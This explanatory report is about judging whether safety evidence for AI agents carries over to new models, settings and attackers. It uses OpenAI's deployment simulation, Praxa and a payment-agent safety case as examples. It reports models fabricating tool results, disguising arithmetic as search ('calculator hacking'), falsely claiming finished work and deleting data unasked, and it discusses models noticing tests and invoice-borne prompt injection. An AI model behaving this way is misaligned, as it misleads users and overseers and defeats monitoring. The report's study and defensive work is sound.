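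In a post of 24 September, Waymo (2026) describes its 841 fewer injury crashes as "prevented", which goes a little beyond the evidence. The figure estimates how many more injury crashes average drivers would have had over the same miles, but some passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home. The comparison strongly supports the claim that Waymo's service has fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. It is weaker evidence about how many people avoided injury because the service exists, or which part of the system is responsible for the lower crash rate.

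### Assigned groups and a study that has not been run

*From Proposal to Verified Effect* (Creadore, 2026) describes Praxa, software that sits between an AI agent and the services it uses. One small experiment tested a "reliability layer" that made an agent plan, check its work and undo failed changes. The agent attempted each of 12 computing tasks three times with the layer and three times without it. Both versions faced the same tasks, so neither could have done better just by getting easier ones, which was possible in Deng's study.

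The versions with and without the layer each succeeded in 17 of 36 attempts, but the version with the layer used 37 per cent more input tokens and 51 per cent more output tokens. The layer raised the number of successes from zero to two on one task and lowered it by one on each of two others, so a report on the first task alone would have made it look effective.

The experiment had its own weaknesses. All the attempts without the layer came first, the two versions had different build settings, and 12 tasks are too few to rule out a modest benefit. It also measured task completion on a benchmark, so it provides no evidence about whether such a layer prevents harm in real use.

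Creadore has since written a protocol for a larger study of unauthorised actions, which would compare four arrangements in a simulated environment:

1. The agent acts directly, with nothing in between.
2. A gateway applies fixed permissions.
3. A program checks each action against a policy, and a separate component holds the passwords and carries out the action.
4. The full Praxa system also checks afterwards what actually happened.

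The plan has 420 groups of scenarios, covering 14 kinds of attack or fault. In one kind, an attacker substitutes a different approval. In another, a service confirms an action that never took place. The main outcome is whether a scenario leads to any unauthorised effect. The researchers would check this in the simulator's ledgers of changes, protected data access and outgoing information, where entries can be added but not altered. The agent's report and Praxa's "verified" label don't count. This would be like the payment company counting thefts from the bank's records instead of the gate's log.

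To pass, the full system must prevent unauthorised effects, make fewer false claims of success than the third arrangement, and complete nearly as many legitimate tasks. The proposed limit is a shortfall of five percentage points in task completion, so a system that refused everything would fail. Six further tests would each remove one mechanism, such as the link between an approval and an exact action, to find out which mechanisms matter.

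The study has not been run, and Creadore lists it as on hold. Creadore also says that publishing the protocol doesn't amount to preregistration, which means formally recording a plan before a study begins. Preregistration would require a signed and dated record of the exact versions before the first trial. The limits on acceptable performance loss also need an independent justification.

Fixing the outcomes now makes it harder to choose flattering ones later, and the ledgers prevent any of the four systems from judging its own results. But the planned attacks are also fixed in advance, and Creadore leaves for future work an attacker who adapts to the defences. Even a clear win for the full system would not show that its users lose less money, because real thieves can change their methods or choose another victim.

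## Can records from one deployment support claims about the next?

Waymo's mileage and the other comparisons describe past periods. The payment company would like its past records to also support claim 4, that the gate, the monitor and the savings will hold up after something changes. How well the records support that claim depends on what changes.

### Four kinds of change

A system's failure rate, Σ P(x) · O(x), depends on the mix of requests, P, and on which requests make the system fail, O. A new model changes O because it may fail on different requests. New suppliers change P. A new rule changes O directly and may also change P if people adjust to it. Thieves change P on purpose by looking for requests that make the system fail.

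| What changes | Example | What the company can still use from its old records |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent's supplier releases a new version | The old invoices, as test material for the new agent |
| Protocol | The gate's limit falls from $10,000 to $5,000 | The old requests, to count how many would now need approval |
| Users | The company opens a branch abroad | Results for each familiar kind of request, reweighted to the new mix |
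| Adversary | Thieves start faking phone calls from suppliers | Results for the old kinds of fraud, as long as thieves still use them |

These changes often happen together. If a new model reads invoices better, staff will probably give it harder ones, so the mix of requests changes along with the model.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tested a way to use old records when the model changes. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call it deployment simulation. It has five steps:

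1. **Sample.** The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. **Replay.** The new model writes the next reply.
3. **Search.** An automated audit looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. **Freeze and predict.** The developer fixes the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
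5. **Compare.** After release, the developer applies the same grading to live conversations with the new model. It checks whether the audit missed anything new, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

The payment company could do something similar. It would cut off each old record just before the agent acted, let the new agent choose the next action, and make sure that no money moved.

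Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, OpenAI's own staff, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, other companies' software that calls the models directly, the coding agent Codex, and conversations with attached files. A payment agent that reads attached invoices for a business would fall into several of the excluded groups.

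The main test was a set of forecasts for GPT-5.4, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were kinds of deception, such as making up search results. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026. After the model's release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. The main analysis uses these new forecasts, which they registered a day before they looked at the live results.

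### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The "challenging prompts" method, which OpenAI already used in its safety reports, tests a new model on old conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. This method was available for only nine kinds of disallowed content. The previous-rate method assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one did.

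| Test | Simulation | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change, disallowed content, where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 correct (92%) | Challenging prompts: 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Direction of change, disallowed content, all cases | 20 of 27 correct (74%) | Challenging prompts: 16 of 27 (59%) |
| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate, disallowed content | 6 of 9 categories | Challenging prompts: 3 of 9 |
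| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate, all categories | 11 of 20 categories | Previous rate: 9 of 20 |

The 92 and 54 per cent figures are less decisive than they look. They cover 13 changes across three model releases, and only four of those come from the blind GPT-5.4 forecasts. Three of the simpler method's six mistakes were about extremist content. No model had produced any on the challenging prompts, so the method predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong each time. Without those three cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the simpler method 7. The developer also can't know before release which rates will change by half or more, so it can't rely on the simulation only in those cases.

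The simulation made the better forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better than the previous-rate method's, because many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's and assuming no change worked well for those. The simulation made the better forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the other nine.

Two categories show how much the forecasts varied in accuracy. GPT-5.2 had misreported or invented tool results in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207, so it correctly predicted a roughly threefold rise. The simulation was badly wrong about "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.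 GPT-5.2's rate had been 11, so the simulation predicted a large fall when the rate actually tripled.

The typical error was much smaller. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), half of all forecasts for the GPT-5 series were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. But the occasional large error may matter more than the typical one to a company deciding whether to release a model.

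The statistical case against the challenging prompts is also weaker than it appears from the final figures. With the original forecasts of 6 March, the simulation's advantage in predicting rates could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.13). With the April forecasts, it looked strong (p = 0.006). After seeing the results, Williams and colleagues found and corrected two errors in their data, both of which had favoured the simulation, and p rose to 0.047. They say nobody should treat this last result as confirmation.

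### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation is unrealistic or because people use the new model differently. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The users and the model in that replay are the same as in the live deployment, so any difference from the live rate comes from the simulation. They then compared this replay with GPT-5.4's replay of GPT-5.2's conversations, which differs only in the conversations used.

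Most of the large errors came from the simulation. If it had been perfectly realistic, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and say they have since fixed it.

This result is encouraging, but only for small changes in users, because the same product served a similar public throughout and each model followed the last within months. Even so, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, which suggests using the most recent conversations. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show what would happen if a new model could suddenly do much more than the old one.

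A developer can do part of this check before release by replaying the old model's conversations with the old model. If the payment company's simulation can't reproduce the mistakes its current agent is known to make, the company has no reason to trust what the simulation predicts about the next agent.

Deployment records can't reliably reveal rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The payment company's problem is worse, because only about 100 of its million yearly requests are harmful. Replaying the whole year could reveal a lot about how a new agent handles ordinary invoices, but even if a monitor caught all 100 harmful requests, the company could conclude from the zero-failure formula only that the monitor's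 miss rate was below about 3 per cent.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has been tested even less. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. But this is only one success, with a fairly common behaviour that they already knew about when they checked.

### The developer's own study and an AI grader

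OpenAI developed the models, ran the study and owns the conversations, which outsiders can't see. An AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, did all the grading. The agreement between forecasts and live rates doesn't show that the grader was right, because the same grader produced both numbers. If it missed half the lies in the simulation and half in live use, the forecast would still match the measured live rate, but the true rate would be twice as high. Some of the grading also depends on the tested model's written reasoning, and would get worse if future models reasoned less openly.

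In the study's favour, Williams and colleagues published the missed hypothesis, the 21-fold error and their own corrections. An outside auditor could also grade a random sample of the conversations by hand under a confidentiality agreement.

### Does the model notice the replay?

Evaluation awareness is less of a problem when tests use real conversations. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, and OpenAI gives a figure of 5.1 per cent for simulated conversations. In every group of conventional tests, it labelled between 98.9 and 100 per cent as tests, often because of obvious signs such as an exam-style question. In about 0.02 per cent of real conversations, GPT-5.2 also wrote in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test, compared with 1 to 27 per cent of records from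 conventional alignment tests. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

The advantage may be shrinking for agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of them, compared with 2.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76 per cent in the original records. The graders flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's as serious misbehaviour. Astra still had 57 per cent fewer flags when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed awareness, but this removes only the cases in which a model put its suspicion into words.

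OpenAI gives more weight to a different check because the original records came from several models. It gave Sol pairs of real and simulated records, and Sol picked the simulated one as real 42.6 per cent of the time. A rate of 50 per cent would mean that Sol couldn't distinguish them. However, Astra is more capable and may detect differences that Sol doesn't.

### Agents that use tools

An agent's next action often depends on things outside the conversation, such as files, websites and account balances, which will have changed since the original conversation. The developer can't let an untested agent act on live systems, because it might do the damage that the test is meant to predict.

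Williams and colleagues had another AI model simulate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 of their co-workers' coding sessions. When the simulator had little information, a judge comparing real and simulated records picked the simulated one as real only 11.6 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 49.5 per cent when the simulator could use the original session, a copy of the code from that day, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. To replay an old invoice, the payment company would need the equivalent material from that date, including the supplier's file and the bank's replies, so it can replay only the invoices for which it saved this material.

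Evidence from later releases is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the method "still experimental" and warned that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. By the time of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what had happened. That comparison is how the forecasts are checked, and it was missing for the very next model. The method worked better on coding work by OpenAI's staff. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without asking, and monitoring later found increases of similar size.

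### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Independent researchers rarely have access to private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), both at OpenAI, tested this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* using WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their chats with identifying details removed. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of the conversations with five newer models and compared the results with live rates.

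The public data gave rough but useful forecasts. Across behaviours that ranged from very common to extremely rare, 95 per cent were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. In a similar test on three models, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat also identified the better of two models 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deception and similar behaviours only from 3.6-fold to 4-fold.

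Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours they consider most relevant to agents than for the other categories. These behaviours include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. The 37-fold figure is hard to reconcile with the 3.6-fold average, which covers eight categories including all six of these, so they must have calculated the two figures differently. The forecasts were poor because the sampled conversations were mostly short. About two-thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting. A model can't lie about a tool's results in a conversation that gives it no reason to use one. One exception was calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which the replay produced at about the live rate.

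An outside group can also use WildChat to compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly measure ordinary faults, such as made-up facts. They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

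Outsiders can't check their forecasts without the developer's help, because they need to know the actual rates of each behaviour in deployment. Sheahan and Carroll had those rates only for OpenAI's models, so nobody knows whether forecasts based on WildChat are equally accurate for other companies' models. To forecast a payment agent's behaviour, an outside tester would first need a public collection of realistic invoices, bank replies and supplier records.

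### Moving the same system to a new setting

Deployment simulation changes the model and assumes that the users stay roughly the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider the opposite case, in which an unchanged system faces new conditions. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven through the winter in one city without a failure and will stay there for the summer. They look for a justified amount of the winter driving, between none and all of it, to count as evidence about the summer.

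They use conservative Bayesian inference, which works out the lowest confidence compatible with a few stated beliefs. Let X_A be the chance of failure in a random winter driving scenario and X_B the chance in a random summer one. The assessor states three beliefs:

- Pr(X_A ≤ 1/10,000) = 0.8, meaning the assessor is 80 per cent sure that the winter failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000.
- Pr(X_B ≤ 1/10,000) = 0.8, which is the same belief about the summer.
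- Pr(X_B ≤ X_A) = 0.9, meaning the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the summer is no worse than the winter.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assess the claim that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence, they report 84.4 per cent confidence in the claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises the confidence to 89.9 per cent. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, so each old winter scenario is worth about an eighth of a new summer one.

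The exact exchange rate needs checking before anyone relies on it. With no winter evidence, the beliefs about winter shouldn't affect the result, and the formula for a single setting gives 82.7 per cent, not 84.4. The paper also leaves out its proof.

Winter driving is evidence about summer mainly because the assessor believes that summer is no worse. More winter driving can make the assessor increasingly certain that the car is safe in winter, but it can't remove the remaining 10 per cent doubt about whether summer is worse. After a while, it adds almost nothing to the assessor's confidence that the car is safe in summer, and only summer driving helps.

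Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues would support this belief with data on the conditions in each season. In their example, 14 per cent of winter scenarios are difficult, compared with 9 per cent of summer ones, because summer has less rain and darkness. This makes the belief plausible but doesn't establish it. If the car fails in 1 in 10,000 difficult scenarios, that gives 1.4 failures per 100,000 scenarios in winter and 0.9 in summer. But if 1 per cent of summer scenarios involve large groups of cyclists, which the car never met in winter, and it fails in 1 in 1,000 of those, they add another 1.0 failures per 100,000. The summer total is then 1.9, which is higher than winter's.

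The payment company could use the method when it opens a branch abroad, as long as it keeps the same monitor and counts only harmful requests as scenarios. It couldn't yet use the method for a new version of the monitor, because Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues hold the system fixed and leave software updates to future work. A company that changes its model and its market at the same time therefore has no tested method for carrying its old record over.

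### Attackers who adapt

Every method of reusing old records assumes, in some form, that the future is no worse than the past. This is much harder to defend for a monitor that stops thieves than for a car that drives itself, because thieves may change their methods once the monitor becomes good at stopping the old ones, while the weather doesn't get worse because a car has learned to drive in the rain.

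Suppose the monitor has caught 30,000 harmful requests without a miss, of which 99 per cent were crude forgeries and 1 per cent were genuine invoices with altered bank details. For that mix, the record supports a miss rate below 1 in 10,000. But only 300 of the requests were altered invoices, so for that kind of fraud the record supports a miss rate below 1 in 100. If the thieves all switch to altered invoices, the company can rely only on this limit, which is 100 times weaker, even though the monitor has never failed. If they switch to a kind of fraud that isn't in the record, the record provides no limit on the miss rate.

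Thieves who know which type of fraud the monitor misses most often can raise its overall miss rate to the rate for that type by using nothing else. A long record of the usual mix mostly shows how well the monitor catches the types thieves have been using, and thieves will have the most reason to abandon the types it reliably catches.

Thieves can also keep trying. A payment agent might read an invoice that contains hidden instructions to change the payee, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of such attacks in its tests, up from 96.23 per cent for an earlier model. If each attempt had an independent 0.21 per cent chance of success, a thief would have an even chance of getting through after about 330 attempts. A thief who learned from each failure might need fewer attempts.

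Replaying old attacks doesn't solve this problem, because attackers wrote them to defeat the old system. Earlier models did badly on OpenAI's fixed sets of attacks, which OpenAI says is expected because the attacks were designed to beat those models. A new model can therefore look much safer than its predecessors before anyone has seriously tried to attack it. Deployment simulation also keeps the user's earlier messages fixed, so an attacker in the old conversation can't respond to what the new model does.

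To address this, OpenAI also uses automated attackers that adapt to the model's answers. It counts a defence as successful only if the model resists every attempt within a set budget, and it reports how success falls as the budget grows. The payment company could similarly give hired testers a fixed number of tries to get a false invoice past the monitor, and repeat the test after each update. The results would still depend on how inventive the testers were.

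Old records are still of some use against an adaptive adversary. Many thieves keep using crude methods, and honest mistakes, such as paying the same invoice twice, don't change in response to the monitor. A record of those mistakes is a fair guide to next year if the agent and the suppliers stay much the same. The proof about the gate also still holds if thieves change tactics. But a thief can target the manager who signs the approvals, and last year's signatures are weak evidence of how that manager will respond to a convincing phone call.

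## How can proofs, tests and records be combined in one case?

A change can weaken some of the payment company's evidence and leave the rest intact. To decide whether to keep using the agent, the company has to work out what all its evidence supports together. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power do this with a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee and colleagues divide a safety case into three parts:

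- A **claim** is a true-or-false statement, such as "every payment passes through the gate".
- **Evidence** is something that establishes a fact, such as a proof, a test result or a log.
- An **argument** explains why the evidence supports the claim.

The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is easy to leave out. A report that the monitor caught 300 fraudulent invoices in a test is evidence. To claim that the monitor will also catch fraudulent invoices next year, the company needs to argue that the 300 in the test resemble the ones thieves will send.

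Lee and colleagues sort evidence into seven families. The right-hand column applies them to the payment company.

| Evidence family | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Empirical | Outside testers count the fraudulent invoices that the monitor misses |
| Mechanistic | Researchers find which of the monitor's internal values respond to altered bank details |
| Comparative | The company compares losses in offices with and without the gate |
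| Expert-driven | A fraud investigator reviews the company's list of ways to steal |
| Formal methods | A proof covers every sequence of steps in a model of the gate |
| Operational or field data | Staff label a sample of last year's payments |
| Model-based | An analyst simulates how losses would change if attacks doubled |

The families can overlap, as Lee and colleagues expect. A test of two rival monitors, for example, is both empirical and comparative.

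### A case for the payment agent

Suppose the company wants to show that its agent can pay suppliers for the next six months without an unacceptable risk of theft. A short case could rest on four claims.

| Subject | Claim | Evidence | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | It releases no large payment without a matching approval | A proof about a model of the gate, and tests that compare the program with the model | A counterexample, or an unchecked change to the program |
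| Route | Every payment passes through the gate | Live records: a daily comparison of the bank's statement with the gate's log | One payment on the statement that is missing from the log |
| Monitor | It flags most fraudulent requests, even from people trying to beat it | Attacks by outside testers with a fixed number of attempts | Too many misses, or a new kind of fraud |
| Approvers | They check what they sign | Live records: planted errors and the time spent on each request | They sign too many of the planted errors |

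If the claims about the gate and the route are true, no large payment can leave without approval. To steal a large sum, a thief then has to get a false invoice past both the monitor and a manager, and the other two claims make that unlikely.

The argument doesn't cover payments below $10,000, which need no approval, so the company should restrict its conclusion to large payments or add a limit on totals.

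Suppose the bank's statement for 3 March lists a $27,000 payment that isn't in the gate's log, because an employee used a password meant for emergencies. The claim that every payment goes through the gate is then false, even if the payment was legitimate. Containment verification depends on this claim, which is called effect exclusivity. The proof about the gate and the monitor's test results are still correct, but they don't apply to money that leaves by another route. The company has to close that route, search older statements for similar payments, and check every other password that can start a payment, but it doesn't have to redo the proof.

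The company also needs to know how confident it can be in the whole case. Suppose it is 95 per cent confident in each of the four claims. Its confidence that all four are true could then be as low as 1 − (4 × 0.05), or 80 per cent. This worst case occurs when no two of the claims could be false together.

Software could keep such a case up to date. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Xiaofei Zhao, 2026) describes a prototype that stores each claim with its test result, the test conditions and a fingerprint of the tested file. A higher claim is valid only while the claims below it are verified, and the software blocks any release that breaks the company's safety policy. This would suit the payment case, because the top claim would lapse as soon as the claim about the route failed. Zhao also suggests that two models that vote together could receive the lower of their scores. For the four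 payment claims, that rule would give 95 per cent instead of 80, which is too high.

### How Amazon connects a proof to running code

The evidence for the gate combines a proof about a model with tests that compare the model with the program. Amazon uses this combination for Cedar, a language developers use to write rules about who may do what in an application. Cedar's engine applies these rules to allow or deny each request. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by people who work at Amazon, describes its development.

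The team wrote a model of the engine in Lean and proved seven properties of it, including that the engine denies every request that no rule permits and that a rule forbidding a request overrides any rule permitting it. The model has about 1,700 lines, while the program that customers use has about 15,700 and is written in Rust, an ordinary programming language. The team judged that tools for proving Rust programs correct were not yet good enough, so it instead generates millions of random rules and requests, runs them through both the model and the program, and looks for differences. It repeats these tests every day.

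Some parts of Cedar, such as the parser that reads the text of a rule, have no model. The team tests these parts against general properties. For instance, writing a rule out as text and reading it back should give the same rule.

| Method | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting the proofs | 4 found | The validator, which checks rules in advance, could run forever |
| Comparing the program with the model | 10 found | The two measured the length of a piece of text differently |
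| Testing general properties | 11 found | The formatter, which tidies a rule's layout, deleted some comments |
| Both kinds of random test | 9 missed | The program mishandled "in", which checks, for example, whether a user belongs to a group |

The counts don't show which method is best, because the methods examined different things. The validator bug is one of the nine that random testing missed, since the inputs that trigger it are extremely rare. Comparing the model with the program also revealed mistakes in the model. In one case the model rejected a valid internet address, so a proof about it would have described the wrong behaviour.

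The bug in "in" is the most worrying for a company that relies on this approach. The proofs didn't cover the Rust program, and the random tests never produced an input that triggered the fault. If the program is wrong about who belongs to a group, it could easily be wrong about who may approve a payment.

The choice of random inputs therefore matters. When the Cedar team generated rules and requests separately, the rules often referred to things that didn't exist, so the tests mostly exercised the code that handles errors. The payment company would have the same problem, because a random approval would almost never match a random payment and the gate would refuse nearly every payment. Its tests should start with a matching approval and payment and change one detail, such as the payee or the time of an edit.

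Disselkoen and colleagues suggest using their results in a dependability case, which is close to a safety case. The proofs would be evidence that the design is right, and the tests would be evidence that the program follows it.

### When can two probabilities be multiplied?

The company has two defences against a large payment without an approval. The monitor may flag the payment, and the gate should block it. Suppose the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 such payments and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the gate has a fault. If the monitor's misses are independent of faults in the gate, we can multiply the two figures and conclude that both defences will fail together in at most 1 in 100,000 attempts.

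*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows when such evidence can legitimately be combined. The work grew out of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. The other is simple, hard-wired and possibly perfect.

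Call the monitor, together with the staff who examine its flags, channel A, and the gate channel B. A demand is an attempt to make a large payment without an approval. Let *p*_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and *p*_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The payment goes out only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect, so

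P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = *p*_A × *p*_B.

The first step is pessimistic, because it treats an imperfect gate as failing every time the monitor does. The second step works because perfection is a property of the whole gate and doesn't vary from one request to the next. An assessor who already knows *p*_A and *p*_B learns nothing about whether the gate has a fault from seeing the monitor miss one payment.

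The result depends on these conditions:

1. Either channel can prevent the harm without the other.
2. A perfect B never fails on any demand. A proof alone doesn't guarantee this.
3. Whether B is perfect doesn't depend on the demand.
4. The assessor's doubts about A and B are independent, or the calculation allows for causes that could affect both.

Multiplying two ordinary failure rates would be a mistake. Suppose the company replaced the gate with a second monitor, and each monitor missed 1 in 1,000 fraudulent requests. The product is one in a million. But suppose 1 per cent of the requests are hard to recognise, and each monitor misses a tenth of those and none of the others. Even if the monitors' misses among the hard requests are independent, both will miss

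0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000,

which is 100 times the product. A miss by one monitor suggests that the request is hard, which makes a miss by the other more likely. In general, the chance that both fail is the product of their failure rates plus a covariance, a measure of how far the same requests are difficult for both. Companies rarely know this figure.

The fourth condition needs care even with a gate. If the monitor does badly in tests because the company misunderstood what counts as a valid approval, the gate may contain the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add *C*, the probability of a fault that affects both channels, and assume that such a fault always causes a failure. The bound becomes

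*C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*_A × *P*_B,

where *P*_A and *P*_B are the assessor's estimates if there is no shared fault. In their example, *C* is 1 in 100,000, *P*_A is 1 in 1,000 and *P*_B is 1 in 100, so the bound is about 2 in 100,000. Half of it comes from *C*.

The payment company would struggle to defend such a small *C*, because a payment that takes a route around the gate will probably avoid the monitor too. If the company is 99 per cent sure that no such route exists, *C* is 0.01 and the bound rises to about 1 in 100. A better monitor or a more thorough proof would hardly lower it. The figure is pessimistic, since it assumes that every attempt would use such a route. But it shows why the daily comparison with the bank's statement deserves as much attention as the proof.

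The other two figures also need support. Under the zero-failure bound, it takes about 3,000 tests with no misses to support a claim that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. The gate's figure is harder to justify. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible for simple, carefully analysed software, but admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in and around verified software suggest that even 1 in 100 could be optimistic for a new gate.

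An assessor who doesn't want to assume the doubts are independent can "multiply the claims and add the doubts", a rule Littlewood and Rushby take from later work. Suppose the company is 95 per cent confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, and 90 per cent confident that the gate's chance of imperfection is below 1 in 100. It can then be 85 per cent confident that the joint failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

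None of this covers a false invoice that a manager has approved, because the gate isn't meant to stop it. The remaining defences are the monitor and the manager, and a convincing invoice may fool both, so the company can't multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

Even a perfect second channel can do harm if its designers chose the wrong thing to check. On an American Airlines flight in 1997, a monitoring system treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast. As specified, the system triggered a reset, which blanked the main instrument displays while the pilots were trying to regain control.

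### Expanding in stages

After a period in shadow mode, the company could send a few payments through the new gate and add more as long as nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much confidence each stage without failures justifies. Its main example is self-driving vehicles.

The company starts with a probability *P* that the gate has no dangerous faults, based on its proof and tests. It then handles a number of payments without a mishap and wants to handle *k* times as many more. If the gate is faulty, let *x* be the chance that it would have survived the first stage anyway. The chance of a clean second stage is then

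[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*^(1+*k*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*].

Nobody knows *x*, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest result. That result depends on *P* and *k*, not on the number of payments in the first stage.

| Initial confidence that there are no dangerous faults | Further operation justified at 95% confidence of no mishap |
|---|---|
| 50% | One-fifth of the amount already completed |
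| 82% | The same amount again |
| 90% | 3 times as much |
| 92% | 5 times as much |

If the company starts with 82 per cent confidence, 1,000 clean payments justify another 1,000. If those are also clean, the total of 2,000 justifies 2,000 more, so the company can double its total at every stage. The risk of a mishap is at most 5 per cent in each new stage and 18 per cent over the gate's whole life, provided the initial confidence of 82 per cent was right.

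This allowance runs out sooner if the volume grows. In the last row of the table, a clean year justifies five more years at a constant volume, but only about a year and a half more if the volume has grown steadily from zero and keeps growing at the same pace.

Bishop and colleagues' calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes between stages. This is plausible for a vehicle in a mine but doubtful for a payment agent, because thieves may ignore it until it handles large sums. According to Salako and Muhammad, later work allows evidence from before a change to count afterwards if assessors believe the change is an improvement. A single mishap also removes all the confidence built up by the method. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable in early operation.

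The simple version doesn't suit the monitor, because the monitor is bound to miss some fraud. An assessor could instead start from a belief that its failure rate is below some small limit. A clean record alone could then never support a rate lower than that limit, as with the engineering goal in conservative Bayesian inference.

*SCSC Talk* (2022), the abstract of a talk on autonomous vehicles, argues that expanding deployment because testing was free of mishaps exposes other road users to undue risk. It makes the same objection to arguments that a system is "probably perfect" and to the phased release of updates, and proposes building confidence from the safety case instead. The objection is serious for cars, because the people who bear the 5 per cent risk haven't agreed to it. It is weaker for a company that risks mostly its own money and can cap the amount at each stage. In either setting,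 a clean record is a poor reason to expand if another part of the case has failed. Before each stage, the payment company should also confirm that the bank's statement matches the gate's log and that approvers still catch planted errors.

### Who must show that old evidence still holds?

After a change, either the company has to show that its evidence still applies, or someone else has to show that it doesn't. The choice matters because the company knows about most changes first. If an auditor had to show that the evidence no longer applied, the old evidence would still be accepted after any change the auditor missed.

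In aviation, the applicant bears the burden of proof. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the rules in DO-330, a standard for the software tools that engineers use when certifying aircraft.

| What has changed | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, because the earlier approval still applies |
| Only the environment in which the tool runs | Show that the new environment is equivalent and that the tool's operating requirements still apply |
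| The tool itself | Analyse the effects of the change and renew the evidence it affects |

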